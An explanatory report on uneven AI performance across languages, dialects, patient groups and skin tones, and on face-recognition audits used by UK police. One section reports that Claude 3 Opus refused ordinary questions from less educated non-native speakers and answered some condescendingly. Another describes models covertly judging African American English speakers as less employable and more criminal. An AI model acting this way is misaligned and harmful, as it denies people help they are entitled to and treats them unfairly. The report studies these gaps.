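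*IrokoBench* (2024) gives an even starker example. It compared models of different generations on three English tests that professional translators had put into 16 African languages. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 87.4% in English and from 37.2% to 61.2% in Yoruba. In Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, it fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, which is not far above guessing. The gap between English and Ewe grew from 37 points to 54, and the ratio of Ewe's error rate to English's rose from 2.3 to 5.3. Yoruba's gap with English narrowed in points, but its error ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.1.

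A plausible explanation is that a model needs some minimum command of a language before its general improvements help in that language. Judging by the science questions, GPT-4 fell short of that minimum in Yoruba, while GPT-4o reached it in Yoruba but not in Ewe. If this explanation is right, scores in a language can stay near chance for several model generations and then rise quickly, so early scores would be a poor basis for a forecast.

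Recent translation scores also suggest that models do better in widely spoken languages. On the hard questions in *M-GATE* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest setting scored between 0.86 and 0.95 in nine major languages, including German, Japanese and Arabic. Its overall mean was 0.82, so it presumably scored lower in the benchmark's other languages. Claude Fable 5 showed the same pattern, with a mean of 0.81 and scores of at least 0.86 in all nine languages.

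Translated exams are also limited to knowledge that somebody thought worth asking about in English. A model could score as well in Yoruba as in English and still know little about Nigerian law or Yoruba proverbs. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) partly addressed this by having native speakers of Latvian and Giriama, a language of Kenya, choose and edit MMLU questions to suit their language and culture. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English and 88.8% in Latvian. The gap is only 4 points, but o1 made about 1.6 times as many errors in Latvian.

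### What scaling laws predict for small languages

*ATLAS*, the study of transfer between languages, fitted its formulas to 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measured *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and described the loss in a given language as

loss = floor + *A* ÷ *N*^*α* + *B* ÷ *D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the effective amount of data. *D* counts the language's own text in full and adds text in other languages at a discount that depends on how much each one helps. This addition matters a great deal. When the formula counted only a language's own text, it explained 70% of the variation in loss among multilingual models. With the other languages included, it explained 98%.

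The curves for models trained on a single language were nearly parallel across six languages, including English, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili is evidently not much harder to learn than English from the same amount of text, but it has far less text. In the collection the researchers used, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as much text as English.

Developers can make up for a shortage by training on the same text repeatedly, but each repetition teaches the model less. *ATLAS* gives the value of a text collection of size *U* that a model reads *k* times as

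*U* × [1 + (1 − *e*^(−*λ*(*k* − 1))) ÷ *λ*]

where *λ* measures how fast the benefit fades. However large *k* becomes, the value never exceeds *U* × (1 + 1 ÷ *λ*). If *λ* were 0.25, for example, endless repetition would be worth no more than five times the original text. In the experiments, the improvement for Hindi and Swahili slowed in this way after many repetitions. Once a small language reaches that point, further progress has to come from a larger model, new text or other languages.

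How much training on a second language helps a model depends on the language. The researchers trained models on two languages in equal parts and checked how much training they needed to match a model trained on only one. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same language family. Help often went one way, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B did almost nothing to predict how much B helped A, though related languages with the same script tended to help each other about equally. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language considered, meaning that the pairing hindered learning.

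*ATLAS* also measures the curse of multilinguality. To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language also improves performance in others. The curse is therefore mild, but these figures assume that every language supplies an equal share of the training text, which a language like Ewe could not do for a modern training set.

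Small languages also have little alternative to large multilingual models. According to *ATLAS*, training a model from scratch for one language beats adapting a multilingual model only after 144 to 283 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Few languages have anything close to that much text, so most depend on what large developers choose to include.

On this evidence, larger models should keep getting better at small languages, but those languages should stay behind for as long as they have less text. Yoruba's rise from 80% to 98.5% of the English score in about a year does not fit that forecast well. One reason may be that loss and accuracy measure different things. A model that learned a fact from English text can use it to answer a Yoruba question it understands, even if it would write Yoruba badly. Scores on multiple-choice exams may therefore converge well before writing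 quality does.

### Prejudice against a dialect

English dialects are a different problem, because a model usually understands them. As with spoken dialect, the people affected may never learn that the system treats them differently. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English.

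They adapted the *matched-guise* technique, which sociolinguists have used since 1960. In the original version, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' character. The listeners know nothing else about the speakers, so a difference in the ratings reveals an attitude to the dialect. To test language models, the researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". Unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

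All the models associated African American English with more negative words and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant said, the models chose to convict 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. No court decides cases this way, but companies do use language models to screen job applicants.

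When the researchers asked the models about African Americans explicitly, the answers were much more positive. They call stereotyping of a named group *overt* and stereotyping triggered by dialect alone *covert*. Larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. Several of the models came in versions that differed only in size, so the comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well. It is dated, though, because those versions had at most about 3 billion parameters.

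Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, also made overt stereotypes more favourable but did not significantly change covert ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. The favourability of overt stereotypes rose from −0.2 to 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers argue that developers and raters know to look for open racism and so remove it, while few of them look for covert racism.

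### Do newer models show the same prejudice?

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model to rate tweets from the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. All three models rated the standard version more favourably on nearly every trait. The ratings differed most on how articulate, coherent or sophisticated a tweet was, with an average difference of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for articulateness.

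When a model saw both versions together, the difference usually grew. In DeepSeek-V3 it grew by about half on average, although the effect was weaker in other versions of LLaMA. Asking a model to rank job applicants against one another would therefore be riskier than asking it to assess each one separately.

Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the ratings worse, particularly in the side-by-side comparison. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier study, but Hofmann and colleagues asked what African Americans are like, while the newer test told the model which dialect a tweet was in and asked about the tweet. A model might have learned to describe a group of people favorably without learning to judge their dialect favorably.

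The researchers tried to fix the problem by training LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, but this only partly worked. When the model rated tweets separately, the average difference shrank for some traits, such as laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including intelligence. In side-by-side comparisons, the average difference grew for 8 of the 12 traits.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the test to ten open models and two kinds of Nigerian English. They gave each model the same statement in four versions and had it assess the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. In the roommate test, all ten models associated African American English with negative words more strongly than they did standard American English. On average across the three settings, African American English made negative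 words roughly 17% more likely and positive words about 11% less likely.

The result for Nigerian Pidgin is harder to interpret. Text in Pidgin raised the probability of negative words such as "corrupt" and "foreign", but also of positive words, and it raised the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" almost equally. That looks more like confusion than a consistent stereotype. Nigerian Standard English, a formal variety with high status, attracted fewer negative words than standard American English. Although two native speakers checked the Nigerian versions, a language model wrote them, so they may not reflect how people really write.

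These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji found them only modestly larger than the effect of a meaningless change, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Their evidence that the prejudice persists is that the effects run in the same direction across models. They did not test whether the prejudice grows with model size. They cite an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 understood ten varieties of English better than GPT-3.5 did, but native speakers rated GPT-4's replies 18 percentage points higher for stereotyping.

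Training data and later training may both contribute to gaps between dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because data-cleaning filters remove it. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during human-feedback training, often score standard English higher. A larger model trained the same way would have both problems.

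Models also write the dialect poorly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models used its grammatical features less often than speakers do. Their writing tended to repeat stereotypes about how African Americans grow up, but in a very cheerful tone. This fits the idea that training has made models sound more positive without changing what they associate with the group.

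### Worse answers for some users

A user's background can also affect a model's answer to an unrelated question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B 817 multiple-choice questions on common misconceptions and 1,000 on school science, along with a short description of the person asking. The descriptions varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin.

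On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when they were given no description of the user. On the science questions, Claude's accuracy also fell significantly for less educated users, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country of origin made no significant difference to how well GPT-4 or Llama did, but Claude did worse for users from Iran.

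Some of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers. It declined to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. GPT-4 refused that group 0.03% of the time. The researchers judged 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some refusals imitated broken English. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude also avoided certain topics, including nuclear power, female health and the 9/11 attacks.

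GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were both among the most capable models of their time, so the difference between them probably came from how their developers trained them to behave. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of size. Some of its user descriptions were also caricatures, and few people begin a science question by describing their background. But chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have access to a user's background without the user repeating it.

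As of late 2026, all three models are at least two generations old, so their error rates may not apply to current models. The refusals show a kind of gap that more knowledge would not close, because Claude often declined to give one user an answer it had correctly given another.

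## Do expert-level medical models work equally well for all patients?

Some medical models now match specialists on average but still miss disease more often in some groups of patients. This is often partly because the groups differ in how accurately doctors recorded their illnesses, how good their images are, or which diseases they have. Training a larger model on the same records would not remove those differences.

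### Sick patients labelled healthy

*Underdiagnosis* means labelling a sick patient healthy. It can be worse than naming the wrong disease, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who may notice the mistake. For any group,

underdiagnosis rate = sick patients labelled healthy ÷ all sick patients

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three US collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined (707,626 images in total). In the collection with the fullest patient records, the models underdiagnosed women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than other patients. They also underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women. Training on the combined collections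 did not remove the gaps by age and sex. In one collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients, the models instead underdiagnosed men and people over 80 most often, but the collection included few people over 80.

The models were also less likely to label healthy people in the underdiagnosed groups as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the models were therefore not simply worse at reading these groups' X-rays, because that would have increased both kinds of error. However, the same pattern can arise when a model uses one threshold for groups with different rates of illness. Suppose the model examines 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients.

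| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 800 |
| Sick patients labelled healthy | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) |
| Healthy patients labelled healthy | 640 (80%) | 120 (60%) |
| Share of "healthy" labels that are wrong | 9% | 40% |

Sick younger patients are three times as likely to be missed, but a "healthy" label is much more reliable for younger patients. The 2021 study found a similar reversal: a smaller share of "healthy" labels were wrong for women and younger people. When illness is more common in some groups than others, an imperfect model cannot equalise all of these rates. A gap in underdiagnosis, particularly between age groups, is therefore weak evidence that a model performs badly on one group's images, though the missed diagnoses still harm sick patients.

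### A model as accurate as radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with doctors' reports instead of disease labels. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions, as good as or better than three radiologists.

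The model's underdiagnosis gaps by sex, age and race were much larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions, especially between Black women and white men. The comparison is less certain than its p-values suggest. One p-value is about 10⁻²⁰⁶, apparently because the researchers resampled the same 666 images 1,000 times. Radiologists also supplied the correct answers, so the test could not detect mistakes that all of them make.

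Larger collections give better estimates of the gaps. In X-rays from Boston, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. In a Spanish collection, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. The gap between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

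The age gap was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, which help people breathe through an opening in the neck. But only 163 images showed such a tube, and people aged 18 to 40 make up about 9% of the whole collection, so this figure may be based on a dozen or so younger patients.

CheXzero's internal representations also contained a lot of information about patients' age, sex and race. A simple classifier using these representations could identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than guessing. The model could be using such traits as shortcuts, although encoding them does not prove that it relies on them.

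### Fair at one hospital and unfair at another

An earlier study led by the same researcher, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether removing these shortcuts helps. The team trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient trait and the training method. With ordinary training, the rate at which models missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and people over 80. Some methods that discouraged demographic shortcuts closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

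The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from outside Boston. Models that were more accurate on the Boston X-rays were consistently more accurate on the new ones, but models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston did not consistently have smaller gaps on the new X-rays. Across 16 combinations of disease and trait, the correlation between the gaps in the two settings was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race.

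A gap can open because moving to a new hospital harms one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + change in group A's error − change in group B's error

One model trained at Stanford had almost equal underdiagnosis rates for men and women. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose for both groups, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness test at Stanford would not have revealed this problem.

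Yang and colleagues found that models chosen for encoding the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston, but this may not hold in general. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared ways of adapting Rad-DINO, a large chest X-ray model, and found the largest gaps when it used the layers that encoded race most weakly. Adaptations that raised overall performance did not consistently reduce the gaps. A hospital therefore has to measure error rates among its own patients, but as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test a model on outside data.

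### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Doctors often classify skin by Fitzpatrick type, a scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest) based on how skin reacts to sunlight. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) collected 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. They matched patients with types I–II to patients with types V–VI as closely as they could by diagnosis, age and sex, then tested how well three models distinguished cancers from harmless lesions.

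| Model | AUC on its original test | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three models did far worse on the new photographs than on their original tests, even for light skin. At the threshold from its original test, DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin. Training methods designed to make models fairer did not reduce this gap. Fine-tuning on the new photographs did reduce it, because results improved for both groups but more for dark skin. However, the photographs used for fine-tuning and testing came from the same clinics, so the gap could reopen at other clinics.

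### General models on the same photographs

General-purpose models can now come close to dermatologists on average. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three low- and mid-priced models with individual dermatologists on 78 cases. Gemini 3 Flash's first diagnosis matched the top choice of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist's first diagnosis. On looser measures of agreement, the model was 3 to 6 points behind. Only about 18 patients reported having type V or VI skin, too few for a reliable comparison by skin tone.

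Several groups have run newer models on the photographs that Daneshjou and colleagues collected. Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues reported the largest of these tests in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026). They asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for three possible diagnoses per photograph. A model got 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and none if it was missing. The table gives the average scores for cancers.

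| Skin type | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| III–IV | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| V–VI | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Gemini included the correct diagnosis among its three suggestions for 53.5% of the 656 photographs, compared with 45.4% for ChatGPT. But for cancers, Gemini did better than ChatGPT only on light and medium skin. The gap in scores between light and dark skin was 1.45 points for Gemini and 0.68 for ChatGPT. Gemini's scores fell short of the maximum by 2.6 times as much on dark skin as on light skin, compared with 1.4 times for ChatGPT.

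These products come from different companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of greater capability. Gemini also listed at least one cancer among its three diagnoses for 77% of the harmless lesions. Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve either one's accuracy.

Two smaller tests of GPT-4o, an older model, also found lower accuracy on dark skin, but they are much less reliable. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) reports that the model's first diagnosis was right for 100% of melanomas on light skin and 43% on dark skin. The margins of error imply that the test included only five melanomas on light skin and seven on dark skin. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026), GPT-4o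 correctly diagnosed 10 of 34 lesions on light skin and 6 of 34 on dark skin.

### Skin tone or disease?

Some of the difference may arise because the light-skin and dark-skin photographs show different mixes of diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues could not find a patient with the same diagnosis, they sometimes matched one kind of skin cancer with another. Housley and colleagues found no images of basal cell carcinoma, a very common skin cancer, among patients with the darkest skin. A model that recognises common cancers best would therefore do better on the light-skin photographs even if skin tone made no difference. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed uncommon diseases, the gap disappeared for ModelDerm but not for the other two models.

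In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes by training a simple classifier on the representations of each of four already trained networks, which they left unchanged. For a network specialised in skin cancer, average accuracy, with each disease category weighted equally, fell from 62% on familiar diseases to 21% on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as rashes and infections. Differences between skin tones on the earlier photographs were 10 to 18 points across the four networks and did not consistently favour light skin.

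The 41-point fall is large, but the skin-tone estimate is too unreliable to show that skin tone matters little. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the researchers subtracted the lowest of three scores from the highest, which would usually give a gap even if skin tone had no effect. The two causes can also occur together, because a clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin may see many diseases that are rare in the training data.

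Broader training helped with unfamiliar diseases. DermLIP, which was trained on a wide range of skin images and text, fell by only 16 points, from 52% to 36%. But its gap between skin tones was 14 points, the same as the cancer network's.

### What a larger model cannot correct

Biased labels can cause errors that a larger model will not remove. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a disease, and doctors recorded it for 90 of the men and 70 of the women. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will miss 10% of the sick men and 30% of the sick women. If the test uses the same kind of records, the model will score 100% for both groups, and the 20-point gap will not appear in the results.

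This could have affected the 2021 chest X-ray study, because its labels came from software that read doctors' reports. Doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether the software was equally accurate for all of them.

The skin photographs provide more direct evidence, because biopsies established the correct diagnoses. Dermatologists who saw only the photographs identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. A model trained to copy their judgements would learn to miss a larger share of cancers on dark skin. However, after fine-tuning on biopsy results, the models outperformed the dermatologists on dark skin, so better labels can reduce this source of error.

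Poor images also limit how well models perform. Redness is harder to capture in photographs of dark skin, and a model cannot use a sign that the camera did not record. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pools earlier results, found an AUC about 0.07 lower for darker skin. It also found the highest AUC in specialist clinics and the lowest with smartphones, so patients who can send only a phone picture may get worse results whatever their skin tone.

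A missing medical history can have a similar effect. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 had the correct diagnosis among its top three for 24.7% of real hospital cases when given only the photographs, and for 38.9% when also given the referring doctor's notes. The notes helped most when they already suggested a diagnosis. If one group's notes tend to be shorter or less accurate, its members will benefit less.

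### Gaps that narrowed

*FairLLaVA* (2026) found small gaps in several general and medical models, but these models performed much worse overall than the best ones. A narrower gap is more encouraging when accuracy doesn't fall. On the Boston test images, CheXzero had consistently smaller gaps than an older kind of model trained on disease labels, and their AUCs were almost the same (0.85 and 0.84). But on images from other hospitals, the older model generally had smaller gaps.

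New training images can also help the group that is behind. *FairGen* (2026) used artificial medical images to train a chest X-ray model whose AUC had been 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men. The AUC for men rose to 0.74, which narrowed the gap.

Step-by-step reasoning may reduce gaps caused by how language models respond to a patient's demographic details. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 radiology cases, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. There were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt, and none when the models were told to reason step by step. Because the medical evidence was the same for every group, this test could not detect gaps caused by worse images, biased labels or different diseases.

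## When a gap did close, what closed it?

A gap can close because a system gets better for everyone, or because somebody measured the gap and set out to fix it. Most test records don't show which happened. A few give some indication, because researchers repeated a test after a change or ran competing products on the same photographs.

### A public audit of three companies

In spring 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

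| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and the absolute gap shrank by more than 90% at Microsoft, almost 90% at Face++ and half at IBM. Error ratios are unreliable here because IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men seems to come from a single misclassified photograph in each year. The share of all errors that fell on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the test, is a more stable measure. It dropped from 72% to just over half at Face++ but rose from 61% to about 82% at IBM.

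Publicity seems to have mattered. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates for darker-skinned women similar to those of the named companies 15 months earlier. If general progress in the field had closed the gap, it should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. IBM and Microsoft also both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had commented publicly on the first audit, so the two are not a random sample. Kairos knew about the problem from that audit and still had a large gap. This suggests that awareness alone was not enough, but one company is weak evidence. The companies named in the first audit might also have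 tuned their software to this test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but their paper explained how to assemble the same set.

It is also unclear what the companies changed. IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of training data, but no company published enough detail to separate the effect of new data from that of new training methods.

The size of the improvement rules out poor photographs as the explanation for the original gap. Dark skin can be harder to photograph, and the African parliaments' pictures were generally of lower quality than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru had checked for this using only the South African photographs, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in those photographs and nobody else. If the photographs had made high error rates unavoidable,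 Microsoft could not have reached an error rate of 1.5% for darker-skinned women on the full set 15 months later.

### Why the average gave no warning

Perhaps the companies had not fixed the gap earlier because they focused on average accuracy. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an established collection of face photographs. At Microsoft's 2017 error rates for the four groups, the average error would be 6.3% on the parliament photographs, but only about 2.2% on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people. A developer who watched the lower average would have had little reason to act.

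On the parliament photographs, improving accuracy for the worst-served group was also the best way to raise the average. Darker-skinned women account for about half of IBM's overall improvement and almost four-fifths of Face++'s. Changing the test therefore changed which improvements were most worth making.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), however, warns that audits of this kind can worsen the harms they are meant to expose, and describes five ethical concerns about auditing commercial face software. One danger is that companies fix only the task, groups and products that the auditor tested. Gender classification improved in 2018, but NIST's tests of face recognition still found very large gaps in false matches in 2019. Another danger is to privacy. To make its training data more varied, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs whose owners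 had not agreed to this use.

IBM's own figures also show how much the confidence threshold can matter. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, counting only the answers in which its program had at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%.

### The software British police use

A large general improvement in the facial recognition system used by UK police did not close its performance gaps between groups. The system compares pictures of unknown suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that it got a new search algorithm in 2021. In Home Office tests the next year, the new algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches, but it still produced more false positives for women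 than for men, and its performance varied between ethnic groups.

The Home Office then commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec algorithm used in the police database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs of roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people, and of men and women.

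The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 of the searches. Without a threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in all but three, so there was no meaningful gap. The gap appeared in another 3,914 searches, where the person was not in the database and any match was a false positive.

| Threshold | Correct matches, all groups | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
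|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the absolute gap between Black and white people shrinks from 39 points to 5.5, but the ratio of their error rates climbs from about 4 to more than 100. The exact ratio at 0.80 means little, since the white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false positive. But the rise fits the earlier example with two bell curves of scores.

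A strict threshold of 0.90 closed the gap in false positives by eliminating them, but it opened a gap in missed matches. The algorithm found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. For Black men, the figure was 83.0%. In a police search, a missed match is usually less harmful than a false one to the person in the picture, though it may matter to the victim of the crime.

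### Newer software from another company

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the same test on an algorithm that the Home Office has chosen for its new face matching service. Two photographs of the same volunteer always scored at least 3,981, and no volunteer scored above 3,051 with a stranger. The laboratory left out the scores between two identical twins. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 gave no false matches and no missed matches in any group.

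A Home Office spokesperson said that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is true at those thresholds, but gaps appear at looser and stricter ones. At a looser setting, where 5% of all searches for people not in the database gave a false positive, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.5% for white people. The differences by ethnicity and sex at this setting were not statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women. At a much stricter setting, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, a statistically significant difference.

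A system that gets a perfect score in a small test can still make errors in use. If 5% of Black women were liable to a false positive, about one in twenty samples of 60 Black women would include none who were. The photographs were also sharp and mostly well posed. A blurred still from a security camera would probably score lower against the right person, and the gap between the two ranges of scores could then disappear.

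A third test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), used live video. The same volunteers had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff almost 4,000 times. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, Corsight's software recognised 89% of those on its watchlist. When the laboratory took the volunteers off the watchlist, there were seven false alerts, involving three people. The laboratory found no significant difference between groups, but seven alerts are too few to detect any but a very large difference.

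Comparing the three products at their best thresholds mostly shows that software with no errors has no gap. A better comparison uses looser thresholds at which all three make a similar number of false positives overall.

| Product and threshold | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
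| Corsight, 40 (live video) | 2.9% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 10.2% |

Idemia's algorithm is clearly more even across groups than the other two, so a well-chosen threshold is not the whole explanation. It is also more even at looser settings, where false positives are common enough to give steadier ratios. Black women had twice the false positive rate of white people when Idemia's overall rate was 10%, compared with 16 times when Cognitec's was 13%.

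The tests cannot show whether the age of the software or the company that made it accounts for the difference. Idemia's product is the newer of the two that searched still photographs, but an Idemia search algorithm already had no detectable gap in NIST's 2019 tests, which suggests that the company's methods have worked well for years. The Corsight test is the most recent and found one of the widest gaps. That counts against the idea that newer software automatically has smaller gaps, although live video is harder and may account for some of the gap. The laboratory tested finished products and had no information on how the companies trained them.

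### The threshold the police gave up

According to Wilding and Boffey, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the Cognitec system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

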